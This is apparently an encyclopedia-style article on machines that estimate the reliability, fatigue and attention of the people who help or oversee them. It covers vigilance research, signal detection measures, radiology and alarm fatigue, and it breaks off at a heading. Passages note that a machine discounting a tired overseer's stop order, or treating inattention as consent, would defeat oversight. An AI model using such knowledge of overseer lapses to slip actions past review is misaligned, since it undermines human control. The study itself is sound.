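# Autonomous systems that model the reliability, fatigue and attention of their human helpers

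## What it means for a machine to model the people who help it

Robots, vehicles and software agents that work on their own still ask people for information, judgement, physical help or permission. Such a machine models its human helpers when it keeps estimates of how likely a person is to answer, how likely the answer is to be right and how much the question would burden that person, and uses them to decide whether to ask. The idea developed around 2000 in research on remotely driven robots. It now matters for any automated system whose safety depends on a person who is sometimes busy, tired or wrong.

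A robot may lose track of which corridor of an office building it is in. If its sensors cannot determine its location, somebody in a nearby office could, but that person might be out, on the telephone, or willing to answer but mistaken. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) studied this case in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, using availability data from 78 offices in their own building at Carnegie Mellon University. The plan they computed sent the robot on a longer route past occupants who were more likely to be in, because a robot that got lost on the shortest route might find nobody to ask.

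A helper is a person who gives a machine information, a judgement or physical help when it asks. A helper's availability is the probability that they answer at all. Their reliability is the probability that their answer is correct for a given kind of case at a given time.

Earlier planning methods often assumed helpers far better than real people. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007), the robot can consult an "oracle" anywhere, and for a fixed penalty the oracle reveals exactly where the robot is. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists the similar assumptions made when a learning program asks an expert to label examples: the expert is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges either nothing or the same amount every time. The paper calls an expert who always answers "indefatigable", but it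 does not model tiredness. Assuming such a helper isolates the question of what a piece of information is worth, and it let Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solve much larger problems than they otherwise could. But it also leaves out nearly all the differences between asking a person and reading a very good sensor.

### Collaborative control

In *Collaborative Control* (1999), the roboticist Terrence Fong proposed treating the human as an "imprecise, limited source" of information and planning, like the robot's other noisy components. In ordinary remote driving, where the robot obeys the person's commands, a robot that cannot tell whether something blocks its path can wait, make a detour, or drive on and risk damage. Under collaborative control, it can also send the operator a camera picture and ask whether it is safe to go on. In one office test, the robot's sonar detected a cardboard cat and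 the robot stopped. The operator looked at the picture and answered that it was safe to go on, and the robot proceeded.

The robot chose questions to suit each user. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur described each user by three numbers: accuracy, expertise and "query interval", or how often the person could take a question. A novice had 30 for accuracy, 30 for expertise and 60 for query interval. A scientist had 50, 100 and 30, and an expert 100, 100 and 0. Each question had its own requirements. The robot could ask anyone "My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help?" The question "Can I drive through?" required 50 on both accuracy and expertise, which is more than a novice had. A request to disable the safeguards after a collision warning required an accuracy of 100. The profile also affected how the robot treated the answer. *Robot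 as Partner*, also by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, explained that the robot could take a response at face value or weigh it against other factors.

The designers chose all of these numbers in advance, and nothing a person did during a session changed them. So the system modelled types of people and could not represent one person getting worse over an afternoon.

A small user study by Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), *Robot, asker of questions*, showed why that matters. Eight volunteers each drove a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour while the researchers fed it false sensor readings to provoke questions. Volunteers responded very differently to the same question. When the robot stopped for a simulated rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit, a volunteer with the study name Janeway said, "I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." Another, Worf, raised the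 limit slightly and expected to hear from the robot later. Picard, who received several questions in quick succession while steering through a narrow passage, said he was tired of them and ignored the robot until it refused to move. Neelix compared the repeated questions to spam.

Experts were less satisfied than novices, mainly because they grew tired of answering. This conflicts with the user profiles, in which the designers gave experts a query interval of zero, treating them as always ready for another question.

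Fong and colleagues concluded that human assistance is a limited resource and that a robot that asks too often will lose it. Their evidence is interviews with eight people, with no comparison group or measure of how good the answers were, and they called for quantitative work. The interviews are enough to establish that the effect happens, but they provide little information about how fast or strong it is.

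### What there is to estimate

Janeway also missed several questions because she never noticed the blinking light that signaled them, while Picard saw his light and refused to answer. A robot that records only "no answer" cannot distinguish these cases, even though a brighter light would help with Janeway and would probably make matters worse with Picard. It is therefore useful to track several quantities separately.

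A person's reliability at a given moment depends on both their lasting competence and their passing state. Competence is what the person knows and can do, and it changes over weeks or years. Their passing state, which includes fatigue, attention and workload, can change within minutes. A skilled person at the end of a shift may therefore be less reliable than a beginner who has just arrived.

The first thing to model is a helper's availability, which Rosenthal and colleagues define as the probability of getting any answer. They define accuracy only over the answers that arrive. If an occupant responds to 70 percent of requests and is right in 90 percent of those responses, the robot gets a correct answer to 63 percent of its requests. Their model gives each office one fixed value for availability and one for accuracy, so neither varies with the time of day.

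Willingness is a separate matter, since a person can be present, alert and competent and still refuse to help. MICoBot, a robot that shares manipulation tasks with a person and negotiates over who does what, explicitly tracks the person's willingness. In an example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), the robot's estimate that the person would help fell to 5 percent after two refusals in a row. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80 percent. If the estimate is too high, the robot pesters people, and if it is too low, the robot falls back on skills at which it often fails.

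The last quantity is the burden an interruption places on the person. Rosenthal and colleagues penalize the robot for each answered question but not for unanswered ones, because they assume that people are not bothered by requests they do not answer. That may hold for an empty office, but it does not hold for Picard, who was annoyed specifically by the questions he was ignoring.

### Helpers and overseers

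An overseer is a person who may approve, correct or stop what a machine does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They distinguish this from using the system to do a task. In their example, software looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads the scan with its help is doing the task, while the senior radiologist who audits the resulting decisions is providing oversight.

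The distinction matters most when the machine rates the person as unreliable. If a robot estimates that an office occupant is confused, it can discount the answer, and at worst it stays lost. But if a machine discounts an order to stop because it estimates that the overseer is tired, the check fails in the cases it exists for, when the machine's own judgement is wrong and makes the person seem mistaken.

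Early robotics work distinguished between helping a robot and directing it. In *Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2001) let the robot modify human advice that it found inappropriate, but required it to follow the higher-level strategy the human had set. Rosenthal and colleagues limited occupants to helping by designing the system so that an occupant can tell the robot where it is, but not which way to go.

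In practice, one question can address a person as both helper and overseer. The robot asked Janeway for a number, as one would ask a helper, but the number was a safety limit, and she loosened a check by setting it high so that she would be left in peace. A failure to respond is just as ambiguous. In the system that Fong and colleagues built, it could lead the robot to act with more autonomy. That is sensible if the person is a helper, since the robot has to manage somehow, but if the person is an overseer, the robot is taking inattention as consent.

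### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer can become less reliable by missing more dangerous actions or by flagging more safe ones, and overall accuracy doesn't show which has happened. It can also be misleading. If one proposed action in a hundred is dangerous, an overseer who approves everything is right 99 percent of the time but catches none of the dangerous actions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. The theory separates the hit rate H, which is the share of dangerous cases that the person flags, from the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of safe cases that the person flags.

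From these come two further measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells dangerous cases from safe ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person needs before saying "dangerous". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1.

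An overseer who reviews 100 dangerous and 100 safe actions in the morning might flag 84 of the dangerous ones and 16 of the safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. In the afternoon, with a similar batch, the overseer might flag only 69 of the dangerous actions. If false alarms have dropped to 7, sensitivity is still about 2 but the criterion has risen to about 0.5, so the overseer can tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before but requires more evidence before flagging one. If false alarms have instead risen to 31, the criterion is still 0 and sensitivity has halved. A reminder of the harm a missed dangerous action can do may be enough in the first case, but in the second the overseer needs a break, better information or a colleague. Approval fatigue, the decline in performance of people who must repeatedly approve a machine's actions, could in principle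 take either form.

A machine's recommendations can shift a person's criterion even when they aren't designed to. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But in the three groups that saw recommendations, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people working alone, so they said "present" on less evidence. A system that tracked only the percentage of correct answers would not have detected this shift. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but were no better protected against the shift. The participants were lay volunteers doing twenty word puzzles each,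 so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

### Beliefs and plans

A machine can rarely determine a person's state with certainty, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. These probabilities together are called a belief, and the machine updates them using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the person were in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

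What a robot should conclude from a person's answer depends on how reliable it thinks that person is. Suppose a lost robot is 80 percent confident that it is in the east corridor and 20 percent that it is in the west one, and an occupant says "west". If the occupant is right nine times in ten, west gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and east gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the robot should now be 69 percent confident in west. If the occupant is right only six times in ten, the same answer raises west only to 27 percent.

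The robot can use the same arithmetic to estimate whether the person is alert. Suppose an alert occupant is right 90 percent of the time and a tired one 60 percent, and the robot starts out 80 percent sure that this occupant is alert. One wrong answer lowers that to 50 percent and a second to 20 percent, whereas one right answer at the start would have raised it only to 86 percent. To make these updates, the robot needs a way to check the answers, such as a landmark further on. Otherwise it can only compare them with its own belief, which was already in doubt.

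A machine needs more than beliefs to decide when to ask for help. Many researchers model this decision as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the possible observations, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for what happens. Because the true state is hidden, the solution is a policy that assigns an action to every belief the machine might hold. Finding the best policy exactly is intractable for most problems of realistic size, so working systems approximate it.

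A robot that is 75 percent sure which of two turns is correct must decide whether to ask an occupant. In a small simulated test, Rosenthal and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct turn, took away 10 for a wrong one and 1 for an answered question, and took nothing for an unanswered question. With those payoffs, turning without asking is worth 5 points on average. Following an occupant who is right 90 percent of the time is worth 8, or 7 after subtracting the point for the question. If that occupant answers only 70 percent of the time, and the robot otherwise makes its own choice, asking is worth 6.4, which is still better than not asking. If the occupant is right less than 80 percent of the time, the robot does better not to ask, even if the occupant always answers.

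The hidden state can also include the person. *Modeling Human Expertise for Providing Adaptive Levels of Robot Shared Autonomy* (Milliken, 2017) uses a POMDP to model a user's skill at controlling a robot, based partly on the user's actions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the hidden state covers the robot's navigation trouble, its surroundings, the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful. At each step, the robot chooses whether to continue or ask for help.

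### The loop

A machine that models its helpers repeats a cycle. It estimates a person's reliability, availability and willingness to help, then decides whether a question is worth asking. If it asks, it uses the answer, or the lack of one, to update its estimates of both the world and the person. Its next estimate also has to account for how the interruption affected the person.

In the model of Rosenthal and colleagues, a type of POMDP that includes human observers, asking a question does not change the state. They do recognise that, unlike with a noisy sensor, asking the same person the same question again yields no new information. Repeating a question also made the volunteers who drove Fong's robot less inclined to answer the next one.

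A POMDP can represent the fatigue that questions cause through its probabilities of moving from one state to the next. If each question had a 2 percent chance of turning an alert helper into a tired one, with no recovery, only about 36 percent of helpers would still be alert after fifty questions. A question that is worth asking on its own can then be a poor use of the helper if a more urgent one is likely to come up later in the day.

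## How attention and accuracy change during a working session

To predict how reliable a helper will be an hour from now, a machine needs some model of how people's attention and accuracy change while they work. People often improve before they get worse, much of the decline can come in the first half-hour, and a break can reverse it. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people watch for rare events, with a smaller amount from radiologists and paid image labellers.

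### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. A pointer moved around a blank white face one step per second and occasionally jumped two steps. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, observers had to report these double jumps, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or one step in a hundred. Some people watched for two hours without a break, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them.

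The vigilance decrement, which Mackworth reported in 1948, is the fall in detection of rare events as a period of watching goes on. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85 to about 75 percent over the watch. In the other two, it started around 70 percent and ended a little above 50.

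The half-hour's rest restored performance completely. In another condition, observers waited for a telephone message that came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message arrived. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, since Klein and Feltmate report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They also describe an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance.

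How fast people decline depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that with stationary signals the decline was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's produced larger declines, which he attributed to tired eyes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, found a much faster decline when people watched a stream of images and reported any that stayed on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Their detections dropped within three minutes. In either case, a machine that extended the early decline in a straight line would badly underestimate the person's later performance.

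### Three ways to miss more

In the earlier example, an overseer flagged 84 percent of dangerous actions in the morning but only 69 percent in the afternoon. A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity could explain the drop. So could moments of inattention, which psychologists call lapses, even if the overseer's judgment is otherwise as good as it was in the morning. If the overseer lapses on 18 percent of cases and lets all of them through, detections fall from 84 to 69 percent.

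The table compares the three, assuming the evidence follows a bell curve. The last column shows blatant cases, which are three times as far from safe actions as ordinary dangerous actions are.

| Overseer's state | Dangerous actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Blatant cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84% | 16% | 100% |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 100% |
| Afternoon, half the sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 99% |
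| Afternoon, lapses | 69% | 13% | 82% |

If the criterion has moved, persuading the overseer to flag on less evidence restores the morning's figures. If sensitivity has halved, the overseer could only get back to 84 percent by also flagging half of all safe actions. If the problem is lapses, persuasion can't restore that rate, because an overseer who flagged every action they looked at would still miss 18 percent. It makes more sense to get the person's attention first, or to show the case again later. If lapses strike at random, a second showing leaves only about 3 percent of cases unseen and raises detections to 81 percent. Showing the case again helps much less when the overseer has a strict criterion, because they will probably give the same answer twice.

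The usual formulas for sensitivity and criterion do not reveal lapses. Applied to the last row, they give a sensitivity of 1.6, down from 2, and a criterion of 0.3, up from 0. A machine relying on them would conclude that the overseer had become stricter and less discerning, though neither is true. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) identify a similar problem in vigilance research, where the standard measures count only the responses that report a target.

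Varying the difficulty of the cases avoids this problem. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults. An earlier presentation of the work, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), describes the task, in which people judged for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots was larger than a set size. The researchers varied the gap. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the size of the gap gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity flattens it. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't looking misses even the widest gaps.

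Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write this kind of model as an equation:

P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + φ × π

R is the strength of the evidence, and κ is the cutoff above which an attentive person says yes. τ is the internal noise that blurs the evidence, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. φ is the lapse rate, and π is the chance of guessing yes during a lapse. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

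McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last four minutes and found all three changes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. They had to combine data from many people because one person watching for rare events in short blocks gives too few answers to fit a curve. A machine that watches a single overseer for an afternoon also gets too few answers.

### The dispute over sensitivity

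Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether tired watchers lose sensitivity. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile such results, arguing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found losses in a much wider range of tasks. According to Klein and Feltmate, it covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of those conditions.

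In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these losses of sensitivity could be artefacts. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false alarms, but a watcher who starts with almost no false alarms can't make many fewer. Only the detections fall, so the calculated sensitivity falls too. To test this, Thomson's group asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures and included the names of other animals as lures. Comparing responses to targets and lures, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, disputed the theory and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature.

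Most studies using psychometric curves have since favoured criterion shifts and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalysed data from 553 people doing a different task and found changes in both criterion and lapse rate, but not in sensitivity. This commentary suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants may have forgotten the standard gap rather than become less able to see it. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also traced most of the decline to criterion and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 participants, used fast and noisy displays to provoke a loss of sensitivity and found decisive evidence against one. It attributes the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

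A machine would therefore do better to guess first that its human helper is applying a stricter criterion and lapsing more often. Lost sensitivity remains plausible where the work is fast and depends on memory, which could be true for an overseer who checks a rapid stream of actions against rules from memory.

Performance hardly declines on some tasks. Gyles and colleagues told 180 online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and judged whether together they signalled malicious activity. The detection rate changed by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session. In the model, lapses rose from 5 to 7 percent of trials while internal noise fell, so people were paying attention slightly less often but judging better when they did. The session was short, but the task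 is closer to reviewing a software agent's actions than looking at dots.

### Why attention fades

One explanation, resource depletion theory, is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity. This would explain why See and colleagues found that, in some kinds of task, sensitivity fell more when events came faster. The theory fits the newer results less well, because attentive judgements should get worse as capacity runs down, and in most of the psychometric studies they don't.

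Underload theories make nearly the opposite claim, that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders or the person keeps responding without thinking. Paul Bakan reported in 1959 that people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive. This would be surprising if their capacity were already exhausted. But Mackworth's observers did worse while waiting for the telephone, so an extra task can also hurt performance. Buckley (2016) describes a rival overload theory, in which lapses become more common as a task gets objectively harder.

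In a third account, fading attention is a choice, though not always a conscious one. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that mental effort feels unpleasant because it signals an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could do with the same mental capacity. Watching a clock for an hour brings almost no benefit, so the alternatives become more appealing. Hemmerich and colleagues similarly suggest that long stretches with little reward encourage people to disengage unless the task still seems worthwhile. The jump in performance after Mackworth's telephone message fits this account, but it also fits the underload account, since the call broke the monotony.

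These theories imply conflicting remedies. A person whose capacity has run down needs fewer cases, while a bored person may do better with more. Klein and Feltmate think each theory is partly true and that several causes usually operate together. If so, a machine can't tell from the decline alone which remedy to use. It would have to try one, such as a break or a change of pace, and see whether the person improves.

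### Rare targets

The criterion can also become stricter even when people aren't tired. People often begin a watch expecting more targets than they will get, particularly after a practice session full of them. As they learn how rare the targets are, they report fewer. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this explanation. They also review a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which the share of displays containing a target ranged from 2 to 36 percent. People made fewer detections and fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. Their criterion became somewhat stricter over the session, while their sensitivity held steady.

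Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a task modelled on baggage screening, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many such misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no" quickly, and they found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group attributed it mainly to people needing stronger evidence before reporting a target, and found that it persisted in harder searches. Karla Evans and colleagues reported the same effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 30 percent of cancers mixed into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent when half the cases were cancers.

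An overseer of a mostly safe machine faces the same problem. At Wolfe's miss rates, someone reviewing 1,000 actions would miss 35 dangerous ones if 500 were dangerous (7%), but 3 if only 10 were (30%). Making the machine safer still reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through, but the overseer is about four times as likely to miss each one that remains. If the machine estimated the overseer's reliability from a test full of dangerous cases, its estimate would be much too high.

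### Hours awake and the time of day

A person's alertness depends on how long they have been awake, as well as how long they have been watching. The standard account is the two-process model of sleep, which the physiologist Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds during waking and falls during sleep. In common versions of the model, it rises quickly at first and then levels off, with a time constant of about 18 hours, and falls with a time constant of about 4 hours. The other is a daily rhythm set by the body clock, which promotes wakefulness by day and sleep at night however long the person has been up. Alertness depends on the difference between the two. Someone who stays up all night may therefore feel worst before dawn and somewhat better by mid-morning, despite having been awake for longer.

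In this model, rest without sleep does not reduce sleep pressure, so the half hour away from the clock that restored Mackworth's observers must have relieved something specific to the task. A break can remove the effect of time on task while the person remains sleepy. A machine therefore has to track the time since the last break, the time since the person woke and the hour of the day.

Researchers usually measure the effect of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a button as soon as a timer appears. A response slower than half a second normally counts as a lapse. According to Klein and Feltmate, even three-minute versions detect the loss of a few hours' sleep. Sleepiness also causes lapses called microsleeps, which last from half a second to 15 seconds and in which the eyes partly or fully close and the person stops responding. Buckley notes that microsleeps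 are frequent even in people who are not necessarily short of sleep.

### Radiologists and image labellers

Records from real work are harder to interpret than laboratory data because time on task, hours awake and time of day all advance together. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 in every 100 healthy cases. In laboratory studies, people keeping watch usually drift towards fewer false alarms. Specificity alone isn't enough to tell whether the radiologists had become worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases or quicker to call any case suspicious, in which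 case they would also have found more cancers.

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues compared 40 radiologists before and after a day of clinical reading. Their accuracy at finding fractures fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure separates accuracy from how readily a radiologist reports a fracture, so the drop is better evidence that judgement itself suffers, though the loss is small.

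Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) had far more data but measured accuracy less directly. They compared the wording of 117,402 reports written by trainee radiologists between September 2017 and March 2020 with the final versions after a senior colleague's review. According to a summary by Mou and colleagues, the similarity generally fell over the working day but rose temporarily around midday, which suggests some recovery at lunch. This recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. The changes in similarity can't be converted into a number of errors, because a senior colleague may rewrite a correct report and the mix of cases may change during the day.

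A trial of breast screening in England found no benefit from planning around fatigue. Two readers examine each mammogram, often working through a batch in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same cases. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) changed the second reader's order for about half of the 1.2 million women in the trial. The readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women with the changed order and 0.87 percent of women with the usual order. Either the readers' performance did not decline much within a batch, or their declines did not combine to cause many misses.

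Averages can also hide a few people who change a great deal. Mou and colleagues studied CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats, ships and trucks. The workers averaged 94.9 percent accuracy, but for 18 of them accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the drop was not due to harder pictures. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which were ten extra pictures with a pass mark of 75 percent.

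These 18 are only 0.7 percent of the workers. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 95 percent, luck alone would produce one or two such falls. It would produce somewhat more among weaker workers, whose scores fluctuate more. Still, the individual records show why passing the attention checks is weak evidence that a person is reliable throughout. One worker passed nine of the ten checks, yet fell to about 15 percent accuracy for around twenty pictures and then recovered. Another improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. A third, who did fail the checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply.

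Early improvement like the second worker's is common. Teichner cites two experiments in which practice considerably reduced misses, but suspects that repeated sessions also wore down motivation. The algorithm in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a fatigue curve that includes this early improvement but assumes negligible recovery within a session. The radiologists' midday improvement calls that assumption into question.

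A machine also can't safely guess how a person's attention will change during a session from a general fact about them, such as their age. Robison et al. (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, found that older adults sustained their attention for longer than younger ones, even though attention tends to decline with age. The researchers could not fully explain why.

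## Alarm fatigue and approval fatigue

Mackworth's observers watched a silent clock, but people who help or oversee a machine usually get alarms or requests from it, and each one can change how they respond to the next. Alarm fatigue is the slower, weaker or missing response of people who have heard many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. Approval fatigue is the equivalent for requests to approve an action. Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, while the evidence on approval fatigue is newer and comes mainly from programmers who work with AI agents.

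### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose one in 1,000 of a machine's actions is hazardous, and a detector catches 95 percent of hazardous actions but wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. For every 1,000 actions, the overseer gets about 51 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%

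The detector's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged actions that are safe, is about 99.995 percent here, even though almost all of its alarms are false.

Most alarms are false because hazards are rare. If the machine became ten times safer, the overseer would still get about 50 alarms per 1,000 actions, but only about one in 530 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the original hazard rate, the detector would have to flag safe actions about fifty times less often. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV (the share of alarms that are real).

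### Hospital monitors

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American hospital had a fatal cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe the case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, then count the alarms in five intensive care units in San Francisco. In 31 days, monitors attached to 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day.

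Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8 percent of them false. The share ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, which is rapidly fatal, to 97 percent for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. One patient with unusually weak electrical signals in some leads accounted for 45 percent of the checked alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on which patients were in the hospital that month.

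True alarms were often no more useful than false ones. Only 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. This count excludes one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Another patient had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

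Older and smaller counts show the same pattern. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites a count of 2,942 alarms in 298 hours, of which 86 percent were false and another 6 percent were true but irrelevant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a children's unit where 5.5 percent of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment.

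These counts don't show that anyone responded worse. To measure responses, Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital and timed how long their 36 nurses took to come to the room or look in after an alarm that sounded when no clinician was there. They compared those times with the number of alarms needing no action from the same patient's monitor in the previous two hours. The first two columns of times come from a statistical model, and the last two were observed directly.

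| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, modelled | Ward, until half of alarms had a response | Ward, until three-quarters had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The nurses on the ward slowed down more for some alarms than for others. After 80 or more useless alarms, they still reached half of the new alarms within about eight minutes, but a quarter went without a response for nearly an hour or longer. A machine that tracked only a helper's typical response time would miss these long delays. The sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, and a nurse with a very sick patient may simply have had more to do.

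### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often

Doctors also dismiss most of the written warnings in electronic health records. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, in which each exposure to an alert weakens the response to the next. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

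Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder. But the chance of acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who averaged five per visit would accept about half as large a share as one who averaged three. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance was a further 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of such repeats. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its repeats 88 percent of the time.

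If clinicians become desensitized to a reminder, their acceptance of it should peak early and then decline. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found this pattern in only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the decline. However, six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already receive thousands of alerts a year may have little responsiveness left to lose. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a study did fall, from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

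All of this evidence is observational, and it can't show whether the clinicians' dismissals were wrong. It does suggest that a machine should consider how many questions it asks at once and how many it has asked before, as well as how busy the person is.

### Crying wolf

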